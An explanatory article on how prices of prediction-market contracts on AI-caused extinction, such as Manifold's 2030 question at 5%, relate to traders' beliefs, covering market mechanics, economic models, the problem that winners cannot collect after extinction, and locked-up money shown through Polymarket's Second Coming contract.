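# What market prices on AI-caused extinction and other existential risks reveal about their probability

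## How a contract on extinction works and when its price equals a probability

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Most trading is on sport, elections and economic data, but a few contracts concern existential risks, meaning threats that could kill everyone or ruin humanity's prospects for good. The best known of these is "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2030?", created by the user Martin Randall on Manifold, a website where people bet points called mana against one another. In June 2026 it stood at 5%, with 1,105 traders and a volume of 7.3 million mana, the fourteenth highest among some 185,000 markets, according to Accrue's *Manifold Markets*, an index of the site. (The index prints a dollar sign before the volume, but the unit is mana.) A companion question with a 2100 deadline stood at 14% with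 814 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

In many markets, a price of 5% can reasonably be read as a one-in-twenty chance, and economists have worked out fairly exactly when this is so. But they had in mind events like elections and horse races, after which winning bettors can collect their money, whereas nobody would be left to collect on a bet that humanity goes extinct.

### Shares, rules and resolution

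A Yes share in such a contract pays 1 if the event happens by the deadline, and a No share pays 1 if it does not. Exactly one of them will pay, so together they cost 1. The contract's price is the current cost of a Yes share, which most sites display as a percentage chance. At 5%, a Yes share costs 0.05 mana and a No share costs 0.95. If people are still alive in 2030, each No share pays 1 mana, a gain of 5.3%. If AI has killed everyone, each Yes share is nominally worth twenty times what it cost.

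Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two large American platforms, bet against one another rather than against the house, and they can sell their positions at any time before the contract resolves (Fortune, 2025).

The contract's rules determine what counts as extinction. A related Manifold market covers extinction from any cause before 2030 and resolves No if even one human is alive anywhere on 1 January 2030. Its rules define a human as a biological creature who descends, through live births, from the humans of about the year 2000, or who could have children with them. Digital copies of people therefore do not count as survivors. The AI question is narrower in one respect, since its title requires AI to be the cause.

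Someone then has to declare the result, which is called resolution. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally does this. On Kalshi, a staff member decides, and on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency vote, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explained in January 2026.

### How a trade sets the price

There are two common ways to bring buyers and sellers together. Kalshi uses an order book, a public list of offers. One trader, the maker, posts an offer to buy Yes or No at a stated price, and another, the taker, accepts it. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from 7 May 2025, a contract on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A taker could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. Buying both would cost 104 cents and pay out a dollar, because the highest offer to buy Yes was only 28 cents. Only $33.60 worth of Yes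 was available at 32 cents, with another $3,336 worth at 33 cents.

The percentage on Kalshi's page is the price of the last trade, in this case 28 cents, while a new buyer would have paid 32. A four-cent gap hardly matters at that level, but around a price of 5% it would stretch from 3 to 7 cents, and a reader who saw only the displayed percentage would not know which price in that range to use. Kalshi also quotes only whole cents from 1 to 99, so no price can express a chance of one in a thousand.

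Manifold instead uses an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and shifts it after each trade, so nobody has to wait for a counterparty. Somebody has to fund the market maker, and according to an early explainer on the EA Forum, creating a market cost 50 mana, which then became the pool that others traded against.

A simple version of such a formula keeps the number of Yes shares in the pool, multiplied by the number of No shares, constant. If a pool holds 1,900 Yes and 100 No shares, the price of Yes is the No shares' fraction of the total, 100 out of 2,000, or 5%. When a trader spends 10 mana on Yes, the market converts the mana into 10 Yes and 10 No shares, adds them to the pool, and gives the trader enough Yes shares to bring the product back to 190,000. The trader receives about 183 Yes shares at an average of 0.055 mana each, and the price rises to 6%. In a pool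 ten times as large, the same purchase would raise the price only to 5.1%. A market's liquidity is the amount of money it takes to move the price by a given amount, and the displayed percentage doesn't show it.

### Where extinction contracts trade

Manifold is a play-money market. Users cannot turn its currency, mana, into cash, according to the notes on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a much smaller market that also stood at 5% in March 2025. Traders can win only reputation on the site and more mana to bet with. Asterisk (2026) reported that Manifold is the only one of these venues that lets users write their own questions, which they can do on any topic. This is probably the main reason the extinction contracts are there.

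Kalshi and Polymarket use real money and together handle billions of dollars in trades a month. Kalshi has held a federal licence since November 2020, which lets it operate without a cap on stakes. About 90% of its volume is sports betting, by Asterisk's count, and over 80% of Polymarket's is sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections. Across the two exchanges, Asterisk also counted 2,821 markets on risks such as military strikes, measles cases and bank failures. Trading in these markets totalled $3.8 billion, with a median of $82,000 per market.

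Neither platform appears to list a contract on human extinction. The nearest things they have offered concern disasters that most people would survive:

- In June 2026 Polymarket had a contract at 5% on the World Health Organization declaring a hantavirus pandemic that year, with about $14 million traded. It had touched 19% in May, when news of an outbreak on a cruise ship broke, as Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reported.
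- Polymarket also runs "Nothing ever happens: 2026", which pays only if none of roughly a dozen unlikely events occurs, among them a meteor strike and a major volcanic eruption. Mint's *What will Kevin Warsh do if America’s economy breaks?* put the return at around 30%. That works out at a price of about 77 cents, or a 23% chance that something on the list happens.
- A Polymarket contract on a nuclear detonation lasted a few hours. It drew close to a million dollars in trades before the company deleted it, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*.

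Taste and regulation both limit what these companies will list. Astral Codex Ten observed that American regulators tolerate sports betting but disapprove of contracts that might seem insensitive, such as bets on wars. That constrains Kalshi more than Polymarket, which operated offshore for years and was moving onshore at the start of 2026. beSpacific's *Polymarket hosts a future hellscape* (2026) reports that Kalshi's terms kept it from paying out on the death of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei. Kalshi is therefore unlikely to list a contract on human extinction.

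Metaculus, often mentioned alongside these venues, combines probabilities that its users submit. It is not a market and has no prices, because nobody buys or sells anything there.

### Why a price might be a probability

The argument for reading a price as a probability is that traders expect to profit by correcting a price they think is wrong. Suppose the price of Yes is 5% and a trader thinks the true chance is 1%. A No share costs 0.95 and is worth 0.99 on average to this trader, who buys it for an expected profit of 0.04 and pushes the price of Yes down. Another trader, who thinks the chance is 10%, expects a Yes share bought for 0.05 to be worth 0.10 on average, so this trader buys Yes and pushes its price up. People who know something have the most to gain from trading, so their knowledge ends up in the price. The price stops moving when nobody with money left expects to profit from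 trading.

The believer expects to gain 100% on the stake and the sceptic only 4.2%, although the sceptic's probability is proportionally further from the price (a fifth of it, while the believer's is twice it). When a price is already near zero, traders who think it is too high have little to gain by correcting it.

People tend to confuse the claim that a contract's price equals its traders' average belief with the claim that the price is a good forecast, whatever the traders believe. When Manski first circulated the criticism set out below, Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replied that only the second claim had ever mattered, and called his paper "something of a red herring". That reply is strong for most markets, because one can collect thousands of finished contracts, sort them by price and count how often each group paid out. Bürgi and colleagues did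 so with over 300,000 Kalshi prices and found that higher-priced contracts win more often, roughly in line with their prices, though the cheapest ones win less often than their prices imply.

Nobody can do that count for human extinction, because no contract on it has ever resolved Yes and none ever will. Anyone who treats the 5% as a probability therefore has to rely on theory much more than a reader of election odds does, and how the price relates to traders' beliefs becomes important.

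### When the price equals the average belief

The economist Charles Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumed that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the expected payout and not about the danger of losing everything. Each trader has a fixed budget and a fixed belief about the probability, and is too small to move the price alone. Traders whose belief is above the price spend their entire budget on Yes, and those whose belief is below it spend it all on No.

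Suppose the price is 5% and 100 traders have 100 mana each. Every Yes share needs a matching No share, so the two sides must buy equal numbers. If 5 traders choose Yes, their 500 mana buys 10,000 shares at 0.05, and the other 95 traders' 9,500 mana buys 10,000 No shares at 0.95. No other split would balance at that price. In general, the price equals the proportion of money held by traders whose belief is higher than the price. A price of 5% is therefore at the 95th percentile of beliefs, and nearly everyone in the market thinks the event is less than 5% likely.

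How much less likely, the price cannot reveal, because a trader who believes 6% and a trader who believes 99% place the same bet. The average belief can lie anywhere between two extremes:

- At the low end, 95 traders think extinction impossible and 5 put it a hair above 5%. The average is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.
- At the high end, 95 traders put it a hair below 5% and 5 are certain of it. The average is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or 9.75%.

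If the price is p, the limits on the average belief are p² and 2p − p². Manski points out that this interval is narrow when the price is close to 0 or 1, and concludes that such prices are very informative about the average. That is right if the width is measured in percentage points. For a catastrophe, it seems more natural to measure it as the ratio between the limits, since risks of 0.25% and 9.75%, the limits at a price of 5%, call for very different responses. By that measure, the lower the price, the less informative it is.

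| Price | Lowest average belief | Highest average belief | Highest divided by lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.99% | 199 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% | 39 |
| 14% | 1.96% | 26.04% | 13 |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 3 |

Manski shows that the range need not narrow when traders learn from the price. If each trader's estimate moves part of the way towards the price but none crosses it, everyone bets on the same side as before and the price stays the same.

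Risk-neutral traders who stake everything are an extreme case, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered Manski with more cautious ones. Their main model gives traders logarithmic utility, which means that a doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person whether that person is rich or poor. Losing everything is then infinitely bad, so nobody stakes everything without being certain. A trader with wealth y and belief q who faces a price p buys

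y × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

Each trader buys a number of Yes shares proportional to q − p, the difference between their belief q and the price p, where a negative number means buying No. Unlike in Manski's model, a trader at 99% therefore has far more influence on the price than a trader at 6%. Purchases of Yes and No balance when the differences above and below the price cancel, which happens exactly when the price equals the average belief.

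Suppose nine traders have 1,000 mana each. Four put the probability of extinction at 10% and five put it at 1%, so the average is 5%. At a price of 5%, each of the four wants about 1,053 Yes shares and each of the five wants about 842 No shares, which comes to about 4,211 shares on either side. The four spend about 53 mana each, while the five sceptics each spend 800, four-fifths of their mana, to win at most 42. The price equals the average belief only if the sceptics actually stake that much.

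Steven Gjerstad independently reached the same result in work he first circulated in 2004, as Manski acknowledges in a postscript. The result does not require beliefs to be spread symmetrically around their average, although later summaries, including the one by Bürgi and colleagues, add that condition. Symmetry belongs to a separate result by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, who show that the price also equals the average belief without logarithmic utility if both the beliefs and the traders' responses to disagreement are symmetric. This separate result is of little use for extinction. Beliefs cannot go below zero, so a symmetric spread around 5% cannot extend above 10%, and many people who worry about AI put the danger far higher.

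If traders' wealth is correlated with their beliefs, the price becomes a wealth-weighted average of those beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest this could be an advantage, since people with a history of good judgement may have grown rich by it. A commenter on a list of AI-doom markets that Ihor Kendiukhov posted to LessWrong warned that such markets are "mana-weighted polls". In the logarithmic model, that is close to a literal description of any market. It is unclear whether the traders with the most mana are good at judging extinction risk, because a trader can build up a large balance on Manifold by predicting basketball results.

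Real traders are neither exactly risk-neutral nor exactly logarithmic. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2017 result by He and Treich that, within the standard family of utility functions, only the logarithmic one makes price and average belief coincide in general. Wolfers and Zitzewitz had earlier calculated the size of the gap. When beliefs are spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price typically stays within about one point of the average, though the gap is larger with risk-neutral traders. The gap widens as beliefs spread out, and it is greatest for prices near 0 and 1. They also looked at a real market from the 2004 American presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush stood at 55 cents and about 62% of people in polls expected him to win. Every pattern of beliefs they tried that fitted both facts had an average close to 55%. That is reassuring about elections, but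 55% is in the middle of the scale, where the gap is smaller, and at a price of 5% an error of one point is a fifth of the estimate.

The direction of the error depends on how willing traders are to take risks. If they are more willing than the logarithmic model assumes, and their beliefs are roughly symmetric, the price is closer to 50% than their average belief is, so a contract on an unlikely event is priced above that average. People are plausibly more willing to risk points than savings. But a few traders who are nearly certain of extinction can pull the average belief above the price, as at the top of Manski's range, so we can't tell from theory alone whether Manifold's price of 5% is above or below its traders' average belief.

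All of these results, the favourable ones included, also take four things for granted that hold tolerably well for an election:

- **The winner gets paid and can enjoy it.** Traders in these models buy Yes because a Yes share is worth 1 to them if the event happens. Wolfers and Zitzewitz add that the event touches a trader's wealth only through the contract, which is hard to say of the end of the world.
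- **Waiting costs nothing.** The sceptics above tie up 800 mana each until the deadline for a gain of 42, and the models charge them nothing for the delay.
- **Enough money trades.** Manski assumes a crowd so large that no single trader can move the price. In the small pool described earlier, one trader with 10 mana moved it by a fifth.
- **The referee is right.** The belief q is a belief about the event, but what pays out is the resolution, and a careful trader will bet on that instead.

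## Why a correct bet on extinction pays nobody

A trader who thinks AI has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity before 2030 can't benefit from buying Yes at 5%, even if the forecast is good. The trader would still buy in the models described so far. But if AI does kill everyone, the trader will be dead and Manifold will presumably have stopped paying out. If it doesn't, the shares will expire worthless and the trader will lose the mana spent on them.

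Economists have a standard formula for this problem. It also applies to floods and recessions, but for floods it predicts the opposite bias.

### The value of money in a disaster

Let p be the probability of the disaster, q the price of a Yes share, and k the value to the trader of an extra dollar after the disaster, relative to its value if the disaster doesn't happen. If k is 0.1, the dollar is worth a tenth as much after the disaster, and if the disaster kills the trader, k is zero.

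A person who buys one Yes share gains 1 − q if the disaster happens and loses q if it doesn't. The gain has probability p, and each dollar of it counts k times. The loss has probability 1 − p and counts at face value. At a fair price the two balance:

p × k × (1 − q) = (1 − p) × q

Solving for q gives

q = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

The value of a Yes share to a trader who puts extinction at 20% depends on k, the usefulness of money if extinction happens relative to its usefulness if it doesn't. If money were equally useful either way (k = 1), the share would be worth 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 20% of its payout, and the price would match the trader's belief. With k = 0.1, it is worth 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.8), or 2.4%, so the trader would sell at 5% rather than buy. With k = 0, it is worth nothing, even though the trader still puts extinction at 20%.

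This is the two-outcome version of a formula that Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015) set out in *Market-Based Probabilities* for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. With many possible futures, the weight that prices put on each one is its probability times the value of extra money there, divided by the sum of that product across all futures. Finance textbooks call these weights risk-neutral probabilities, and *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) interprets Polymarket's prices as risk-neutral probabilities.

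A risk-neutral probability is the belief that would explain the price if traders valued money equally in every future. It matches what they believe only if they do value money that way. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), which studies Kalshi's inflation contracts, lists risk neutrality first among the conditions for a price to equal a probability, ahead of common priors, competitive trading, no fees and enough liquidity. Risk neutrality is a reasonable assumption for next month's inflation figure, since a dollar buys about the same whether prices rose by 0.2% or 0.3%.

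The easiest way to convert a price back to a probability is to divide the odds implied by the price by k, which gives the odds of the event. A price of 5% implies odds of 1 to 19. If k is 0.1, the event's odds are 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%.

| Value of money in the disaster (k) | Probability that fits a price of 5% |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 84% |

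The table can't be used at k = 0, because a fair price would be zero whatever the probability. So nobody can convert Manifold's 5% into a probability without knowing k, and there is no obvious way to measure k for an event that leaves no traders to observe. There may not even be a single k. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) lists AI risk among the dangers that investors can hedge only in part, and describes a unique set of risk-neutral probabilities as unrealistic for such risks. Trading would bring people's valuations into line if they could insure against everything, but since they can't, two traders with identical beliefs can value the same share quite differently.

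### Extinction risk in the prices of other contracts

The same reasoning applies to contracts that don't mention extinction. *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats extinction before the deadline as an event that cancels every bet. A bettor who reasons this way ignores the futures where everyone is dead and pays a price equal to the probability of the event given that humanity survives. For a contract on extinction itself, that probability is zero. The post suggests this is a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi list no such contract, since everyone can buy No without ever being proven wrong.

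The distortion is small for most other contracts. The post uses the example of a Polymarket contract on China invading Taiwan before the end of 2025. It assumes that an invasion would delay dangerous AI by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, lowering the chance of extinction that year from 3% to 0.2%. A bettor who would otherwise pay 9 cents for Yes should then pay 9.27 cents. Most real-money contracts have deadlines of a year or less, so the adjustment is smaller than the gap between their buying and selling prices.

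It also matters whether the contract pays before or after the catastrophe. The post imagines a button that launches every American nuclear weapon three weeks after the president presses it, and a contract on whether the president will press it this year. Even a bettor who expects the launch to kill everyone gets paid first, so extinction shouldn't lower the price by much. (Three weeks is not long to enjoy the winnings, so k is presumably below 1 even here.)

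The correction is large for contracts on mass death. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone, commented on the Manifold question about AI killing more than 5% of humans before 2030. He said that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everybody, and that the case where half a billion people die and Manifold still settles its markets is much narrower. Suppose the chance of total extinction is 10% and the chance of a smaller disaster that Manifold survives is 1%. The event then has a probability of 11%, but a trader who cares only about usable winnings would pay 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.89), or 1.1% of the payout. Lowering the death toll in the question makes a payout possible, but the price then mainly reflects smaller disasters, which worried the questioner less.

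### Disasters that people survive

If people survive the disaster, k can exceed 1, which reverses the bias. Feldman and colleagues point out that households pay a lot to insure against a flood or losing a job, even when they think either is unlikely, because they would need the money most if it happened. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 5% and money is worth three times as much to its victims as in normal times. The fair price of Yes is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.95), or about 14%. Someone who read that price as a forecast would think the disaster nearly three times as likely as it is.

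The payoff problem pushes the price of an extinction contract below the probability of extinction, and it can push the price of a contract on a survivable catastrophe above the probability of that catastrophe. Comparing the two prices directly would therefore make extinction look less likely, relative to smaller disasters, than traders believe it is.

It is hard to judge how strong the insurance motive is on actual prediction markets. It requires a payout that would help traders in the disaster. Manifold pays in mana, which can't be used to repair damage, so k is unlikely to rise much above 1 there for any disaster. It could on Polymarket, which pays in dollars. If traders valued money three times as highly in a hantavirus pandemic, the 5% price on that contract would correspond to a probability below 2%. But a factor of three seems too high, because the contract only requires the World Health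 Organization to declare a pandemic, and few people use Polymarket to insure against one.

A bad enough disaster could also leave the dollars from a winning bet worth little. An Australian commenter on the LessWrong post had considered betting on nuclear war, expecting Australia's government to keep functioning when most others would not. A Yes share should therefore be worth more to the commenter than to most traders. But it pays in US dollars, whose value after a nuclear war is uncertain, and the commenter was reluctant to bet.

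Feldman and colleagues accept that market weights may forecast poorly, but still want policymakers to use them in place of statistical probabilities, because the weights include how badly people need money in each future. That argument is reasonable when the risk is a flood. For extinction, the weight is zero, which is correct for deciding how much money to send to that future, since nobody would be alive to use it. But it doesn't help policymakers decide how much to spend on preventing extinction. Their model takes the probabilities of the different futures as given, so it can't put a value on a policy that makes one of them less likely.

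In *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that markets wouldn't price extinction, since it destroys all assets and investors, so he started from disasters that investors survive. The economists Pindyck and Wang had used American data from 1947 to 2008 to estimate the risk of large sudden losses of capital implied by financial prices. They found a 57% chance, over fifty years, of a shock that destroys at least 15% of capital. Hanson extended their formula to two centuries and got a chance of 1.6 in 100,000 for a shock that destroys more than half. With a more pessimistic estimate from other researchers, he still got only one in a million for a loss of 95% or more. He asked how likely extinction could be if investors see almost no chance of losing 95% of capital.

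The extrapolation is the weak point, as Hanson partly acknowledged in a later addition to the post. The formula assumes that enormous disasters follow the same pattern as moderate ones. Recessions and market crashes since 1947 are some evidence about the next recession, but people who fear AI mostly expect a new kind of event with few intermediate steps. An investor could share that fear and still trade in a way consistent with Pindyck and Wang's estimates.

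### Why anyone buys Yes

Yes shares on extinction trade at 5% on Manifold, though their price should be zero if they are worth nothing to their owners. This is partly because buying No ties up mana for years, but somebody must also be willing to hold Yes.

A bet on Yes might still pay in some futures. The creator of Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* noted in the comments that the question would resolve Yes if everyone had been uploaded to computers by 2030, and the uploaded traders could then collect their mana if Manifold still existed. This is a real exception, but it would have to be common to justify the price. For a trader who puts extinction at 20%, a price of 5% is fair only if about 4.2 of those 20 percentage points come from futures in which the winners can use their mana as well as they can today. Uploading, or something equally convenient, would then have to account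 for about a fifth of the trader's probability of extinction.

Slow extinctions are a more plausible exception. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* observes that many existential disasters would take time to kill everyone. A nuclear winter might cause a series of failures over several years, and markets could keep working for some of that time, so a holder of Yes could sell at a high price before the end. But mana would be of little use to a trader who was starving, and whoever bought the shares at 90% would have even less time to benefit from them.

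A trader can still profit without a disaster by selling after a scare. Suppose a trader buys Yes at 5% and expects a 30% chance that a frightening AI incident will lift the price to 15% within a year, and a fall to 3% otherwise. The expected selling price is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 3, or 6.6%, and the trader would be alive to collect the profit. Prices in disaster markets do jump like this, as Polymarket's hantavirus contract did in May.

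The difficulty is that whoever buys at 15% needs a reason too. If that buyer also plans to sell, one can work backwards from the deadline:

1. On 31 December 2029, everyone still alive can see that Yes is about to expire worthless, so nobody will pay anything for it.
2. On 30 December, a buyer could only hope to sell the next day. If humanity survives the night the price will be zero, and if it doesn't there will be nobody to sell to. So nobody pays anything on 30 December either.
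3. The same holds on 29 December, and on every earlier day back to the present.

A Yes share ends up worthless in every future where anyone is around to trade it, even if a discovery in 2028 convinces everyone that the risk is 50%. If all traders understand this, and know that the others do too, the hope of resale can't keep the price above zero.

Not all traders reason this way, and if some people will buy Yes for other reasons, everyone else can profit by reselling to them. A speculator on Manifold is then forecasting how worried those buyers will be next year. Changes in the price could still be informative if traders become more worried when the evidence points to greater risk, but the level of the price would be much less informative. A commenter under Hanson's post suspected that traders in ordinary financial markets do something similar, pricing extreme risks as if they could all sell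 before the crash.

People sometimes cite Manifold's loans as another reason to bet on Yes. According to *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it*, a user discussion from January 2026, the site was lending traders about 1% of each position per day, without interest. Someone who spent 100 mana on Yes would gradually get most of it back to use elsewhere, and would never have to repay it if the world ended. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), posted a few days later, kept the free daily loans and added larger ones at 0.03% a day. It limited a user's total loans to 100% of their net worth, and loans on any one market to 5%.

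The loans make a bet on extinction less of a burden but don't make it profitable. If humanity survives, the trader has to repay the 100 mana and the Yes shares are worthless. If it doesn't, the trader has only had the use of 100 mana they already owned before betting. A trader certain of extinction would do better to borrow against some other position and skip the Yes shares. Buyers of No can take out the same loans, which makes it cheaper for them to push the price down, so the loans could well lower the price overall.

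The remaining Yes buyers bet because they enjoy it or want to express a view. The list of AI-doom markets that Kendiukhov posted includes one on whether an AI that wipes out humanity will resolve the applicable markets correctly, and another on what it will make of the universe. Nobody trades on those for profit. On the serious questions too, a user who is worried about AI can spend 50 mana to raise the price slightly and show other people that they are worried. Such bets cost very little, and they are probably the main thing keeping the Yes price up.

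### Prices as polls

If most Yes buyers are stating an opinion, the market works more like an opinion poll. The commenter who wrote of "mana-weighted polls" on Kendiukhov's list reasoned this way, complaining that traders in many of these markets can't benefit from a Yes resolution. The creator of Manifold's any-cause extinction question similarly conceded that the incentive to be accurate, normally the great strength of prediction markets, becomes a drawback on existential risks.

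It would be an odd poll, because one side gets paid for its answer. The logarithmic model from the previous section, with its wealth-weighted average of beliefs, gives a rough idea of what this does to the result. A trader who looks only at usable winnings acts like someone who believes extinction is impossible, whatever they really think. So if honest traders hold half the mana and payoff-minded traders hold the other half, the price is half the honest traders' average belief, and a price of 5% means that they put the risk at 10%. If honest traders hold only a fifth of the mana, they put it at 25%. (The calculation leaves out the cost of locking up mana, which pushes the price the other way.)

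Defenders of these markets argue that nearly everyone on Manifold is honest in this sense, and that many users would be embarrassed to exploit a loophole for a few mana. They think the market would fail with real money, but that with play money people mostly just answer the question. They add that the prices are close to the 5 to 10% often quoted from surveys of AI experts, which would be surprising if the payoff problem distorted them badly.

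This argument has some merit, because 5% is well above zero and a good deal of mana must therefore belong to people who ignore the incentive. But the price would also agree with surveys if traders were simply reporting opinions formed by reading the same arguments, so the agreement doesn't show that trading has corrected anyone's mistakes. The agreement also depends on which forecasts are compared with the price. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which uses AI systems as forecasters, puts the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%. That is less than a tenth of Manifold's price, even though a billion deaths would be a much milder disaster than extinction.

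In an ordinary market, trading corrects mistakes by taking money from people who make them. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* argues that when the bet is on an existential risk, people who overestimate the danger gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. Some proposals are meant to give the winner something usable, such as tickets to a refuge or money paid to the pessimist in advance, as Caplan describes doing in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Even so, people who underestimate the risk can go decades without being penalized for their mistake.

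The nine traders from the earlier example, four of whom put the risk at 10% and five at 1%, show how this would work among people who all bet in good faith. Suppose they trade ten such contracts in succession and humanity survives each time. After the first, the four worried traders have lost about 5% of their mana to the other five. After all ten, they hold about 24% of the total mana, down from 44%, and the price has fallen from 5% to 3.1%, although nobody has changed their mind. In most markets this would be a sensible way to learn from experience, because a disaster would move the mana back. Here no trader would survive to see that happen. If the true risk were 10% per contract, humanity would survive all ten about 35% of the time, and in each of those cases the mana would have gone to the traders who were wrong.

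## How locked-up money keeps the price of an impossible event above zero

In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return before the end of the year. Bettors put about $3.3 million on it, most of it on No, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). Few bettors can have thought the chance was much above zero, but in April a Yes share cost more than 3 cents.

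Traders had little reason to correct that price, because doing so tied up a lot of money for a small return. Protos (2025) calculated in *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return* that, with Yes at 2.9%, a trader had to leave $971,000 with Polymarket until the end of December to win $29,000. In *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*, Parry (2026) compares this with a US Treasury bill, which pays about 4% a year and carries much less risk than a cryptocurrency betting site. If locked-up money can keep the price of the Second Coming at 3%, it can also account for some or all of the 5% price on AI extinction, where traders must wait much longer.

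### The Second Coming contracts

IBTimes UK's *Jesus Christ's Second Coming* reports that people who bought No around Easter 2025 and held it to the end of the year earned 5.5% at an annual rate, before fees. They must have paid about 96.3 cents a share, with Yes at 3.7 cents. By mid-July Yes had fallen to 2 cents, according to BitPinas' *Will Jesus Christ Return in 2025?* (2025). A No share bought then returned 2% in five and a half months, or about 4.5% a year. The price of Yes had nearly halved, but the annual return on No had fallen by only one percentage point. Bond prices similarly climb towards face value as the payment date approaches, even without news.

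Polymarket opened a successor contract with a deadline at the end of 2026. IBTimes UK put its price at about 2% in early January, and CoinDesk's *Odds of Jesus Christ appearing in 2026 double, beating return on bitcoin* (2026) reported that it had doubled to about 4% by 8 February. Orrery's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* (2026) shows the price near 4% again in late April, then falling to about 2% in the week to 3 May. CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* (2026) recorded a price of 2.1% on 12 June.

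| Date in 2026 | Price of Yes | Annual return on No, held to the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early January | 2% | 2.0% |
| 8 February | 4% | 4.7% |
| 3 May | 2% | 3.1% |
| 12 June | 2.1% | 3.9% |

In June, buyers of No earned almost exactly what a Treasury bill paid. In January they earned half as much, so the price of Yes could double without attracting No buyers who wanted a 4% return, and it doubled within weeks.

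In December, Parry put the price range for most of the year at 1% to 4%. Locked-up money explains much less of the price as the deadline approaches. With a month to go, someone who bought No when the event was priced at 1% would earn an annualized return of about 13%.

### Buying Yes to resell it

The wait explains why few people push the price down, but not why anyone buys Yes. Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, considered this question in March 2025. According to Protos, his friend Jesse Richardson, who trades on Polymarket, suggested that the buyers expected to resell to No holders who wanted their cash back.

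Suppose a trader buys 1,000 No shares in the Second Coming contract at 97 cents, for $970. In September, with all their money tied up there, the trader sees another contract priced at 60 cents that seems 75% likely to pay. Yes shares in the Second Coming contract now cost 5 cents, so the trader buys 1,000 of them for $50. One Yes and one No together always pay a dollar, so Polymarket immediately exchanges the pairs for $1,000. After subtracting the $50, the trader has $950, which is $20 less than the original bet, but investing it in the new contract has an expected profit of about $237. Anyone who bought those Yes shares at 3 cents and sold them at 5 made 67%, whether or not they thought the Second Coming was likely.

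The previous section's argument that hopes of resale should unravel assumed that people buy Yes only for its payout or to resell it. But a No holder who needs cash may also buy Yes to free the money locked in their bet, so the price can stay above zero even if everyone reasons perfectly. The same could happen on Manifold, where someone sceptical about extinction may want their mana back to bet on basketball.

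Neyman's best evidence came from the 2024 American election. In June of that year, Polymarket priced the Democrats at 6.5% to win Kentucky, though he thought their real chance was about 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe return of about 16% a year, presumably because they wanted their money free for other bets. In late October, Kamala Harris in safe Republican states and Donald Trump in safe Democratic ones were each priced at about 0.3%. On election day both prices rose to about 1.5%. A general shortage of cash can explain why both rose, but news favouring one candidate can't.

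There is less evidence that this happened with the Second Coming. Neyman joked that Jesus would probably return in an election year, because traders most want cash then. The United States held midterm elections in November 2026, but the one jump Parry describes came in February and had a different cause.

### Other reasons to buy Yes

That cause was a second Polymarket contract, on whether the price of the first would pass 5% by 17 February. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) put the chance in this second market at about 25%. A trader who had bought 10,000 Yes shares in it at 25 cents would gain $7,500 if the main price passed 5%. The trader could therefore lose a few thousand dollars pushing up the price of the Second Coming contract and still make a profit. That price had reached 4.7% when Gizmodo wrote, with a week left.

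Polymarket's rewards give traders another reason to buy Yes. The company pays traders who keep offers on its order book, and scores them by the weaker of their two sides. A trader who quotes only one side gets some credit when the price is between 10 and 90 cents but none outside that range, so anyone who wants the reward at 3 cents has to offer to buy Yes as well as No. Neyman later passed on a comment from a leading Manifold trader who knew the largest Yes holders. The trader said the resale theory and these rewards were both part of the explanation.

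In February 2026 a user known as SixCart accidentally tested the effect of rewards by putting $70,000 into a new scheme that let users sponsor them. Capozzalo and Squiffs (2026), in *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return*, reported over $29 million of trading in the next 24 hours. That would be almost two-thirds of the $45 million total that Fortune (2026) reported in mid-March, so either the $29 million figure is too high or much of the contract's trading had little to do with its subject.

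Joke bets probably matter more than Neyman allowed. He doubted that they mattered much because several people had spent hundreds of dollars on Yes, but it takes very little money to fund the Yes side. By 12 June, according to CryptoSlate, the contract had a trading volume of $63.7 million but an open interest (the money backing shares that people still held) of only $1.83 million. At a price of 2.1%, the Yes shares were worth about $38,000 in total, and the No shares nearly $1.8 million. A few dozen of the roughly 450 traders could have paid for most of the Yes side with a few hundred dollars each. BitPinas found one buyer who had spent a dollar on Yes "for the culture".

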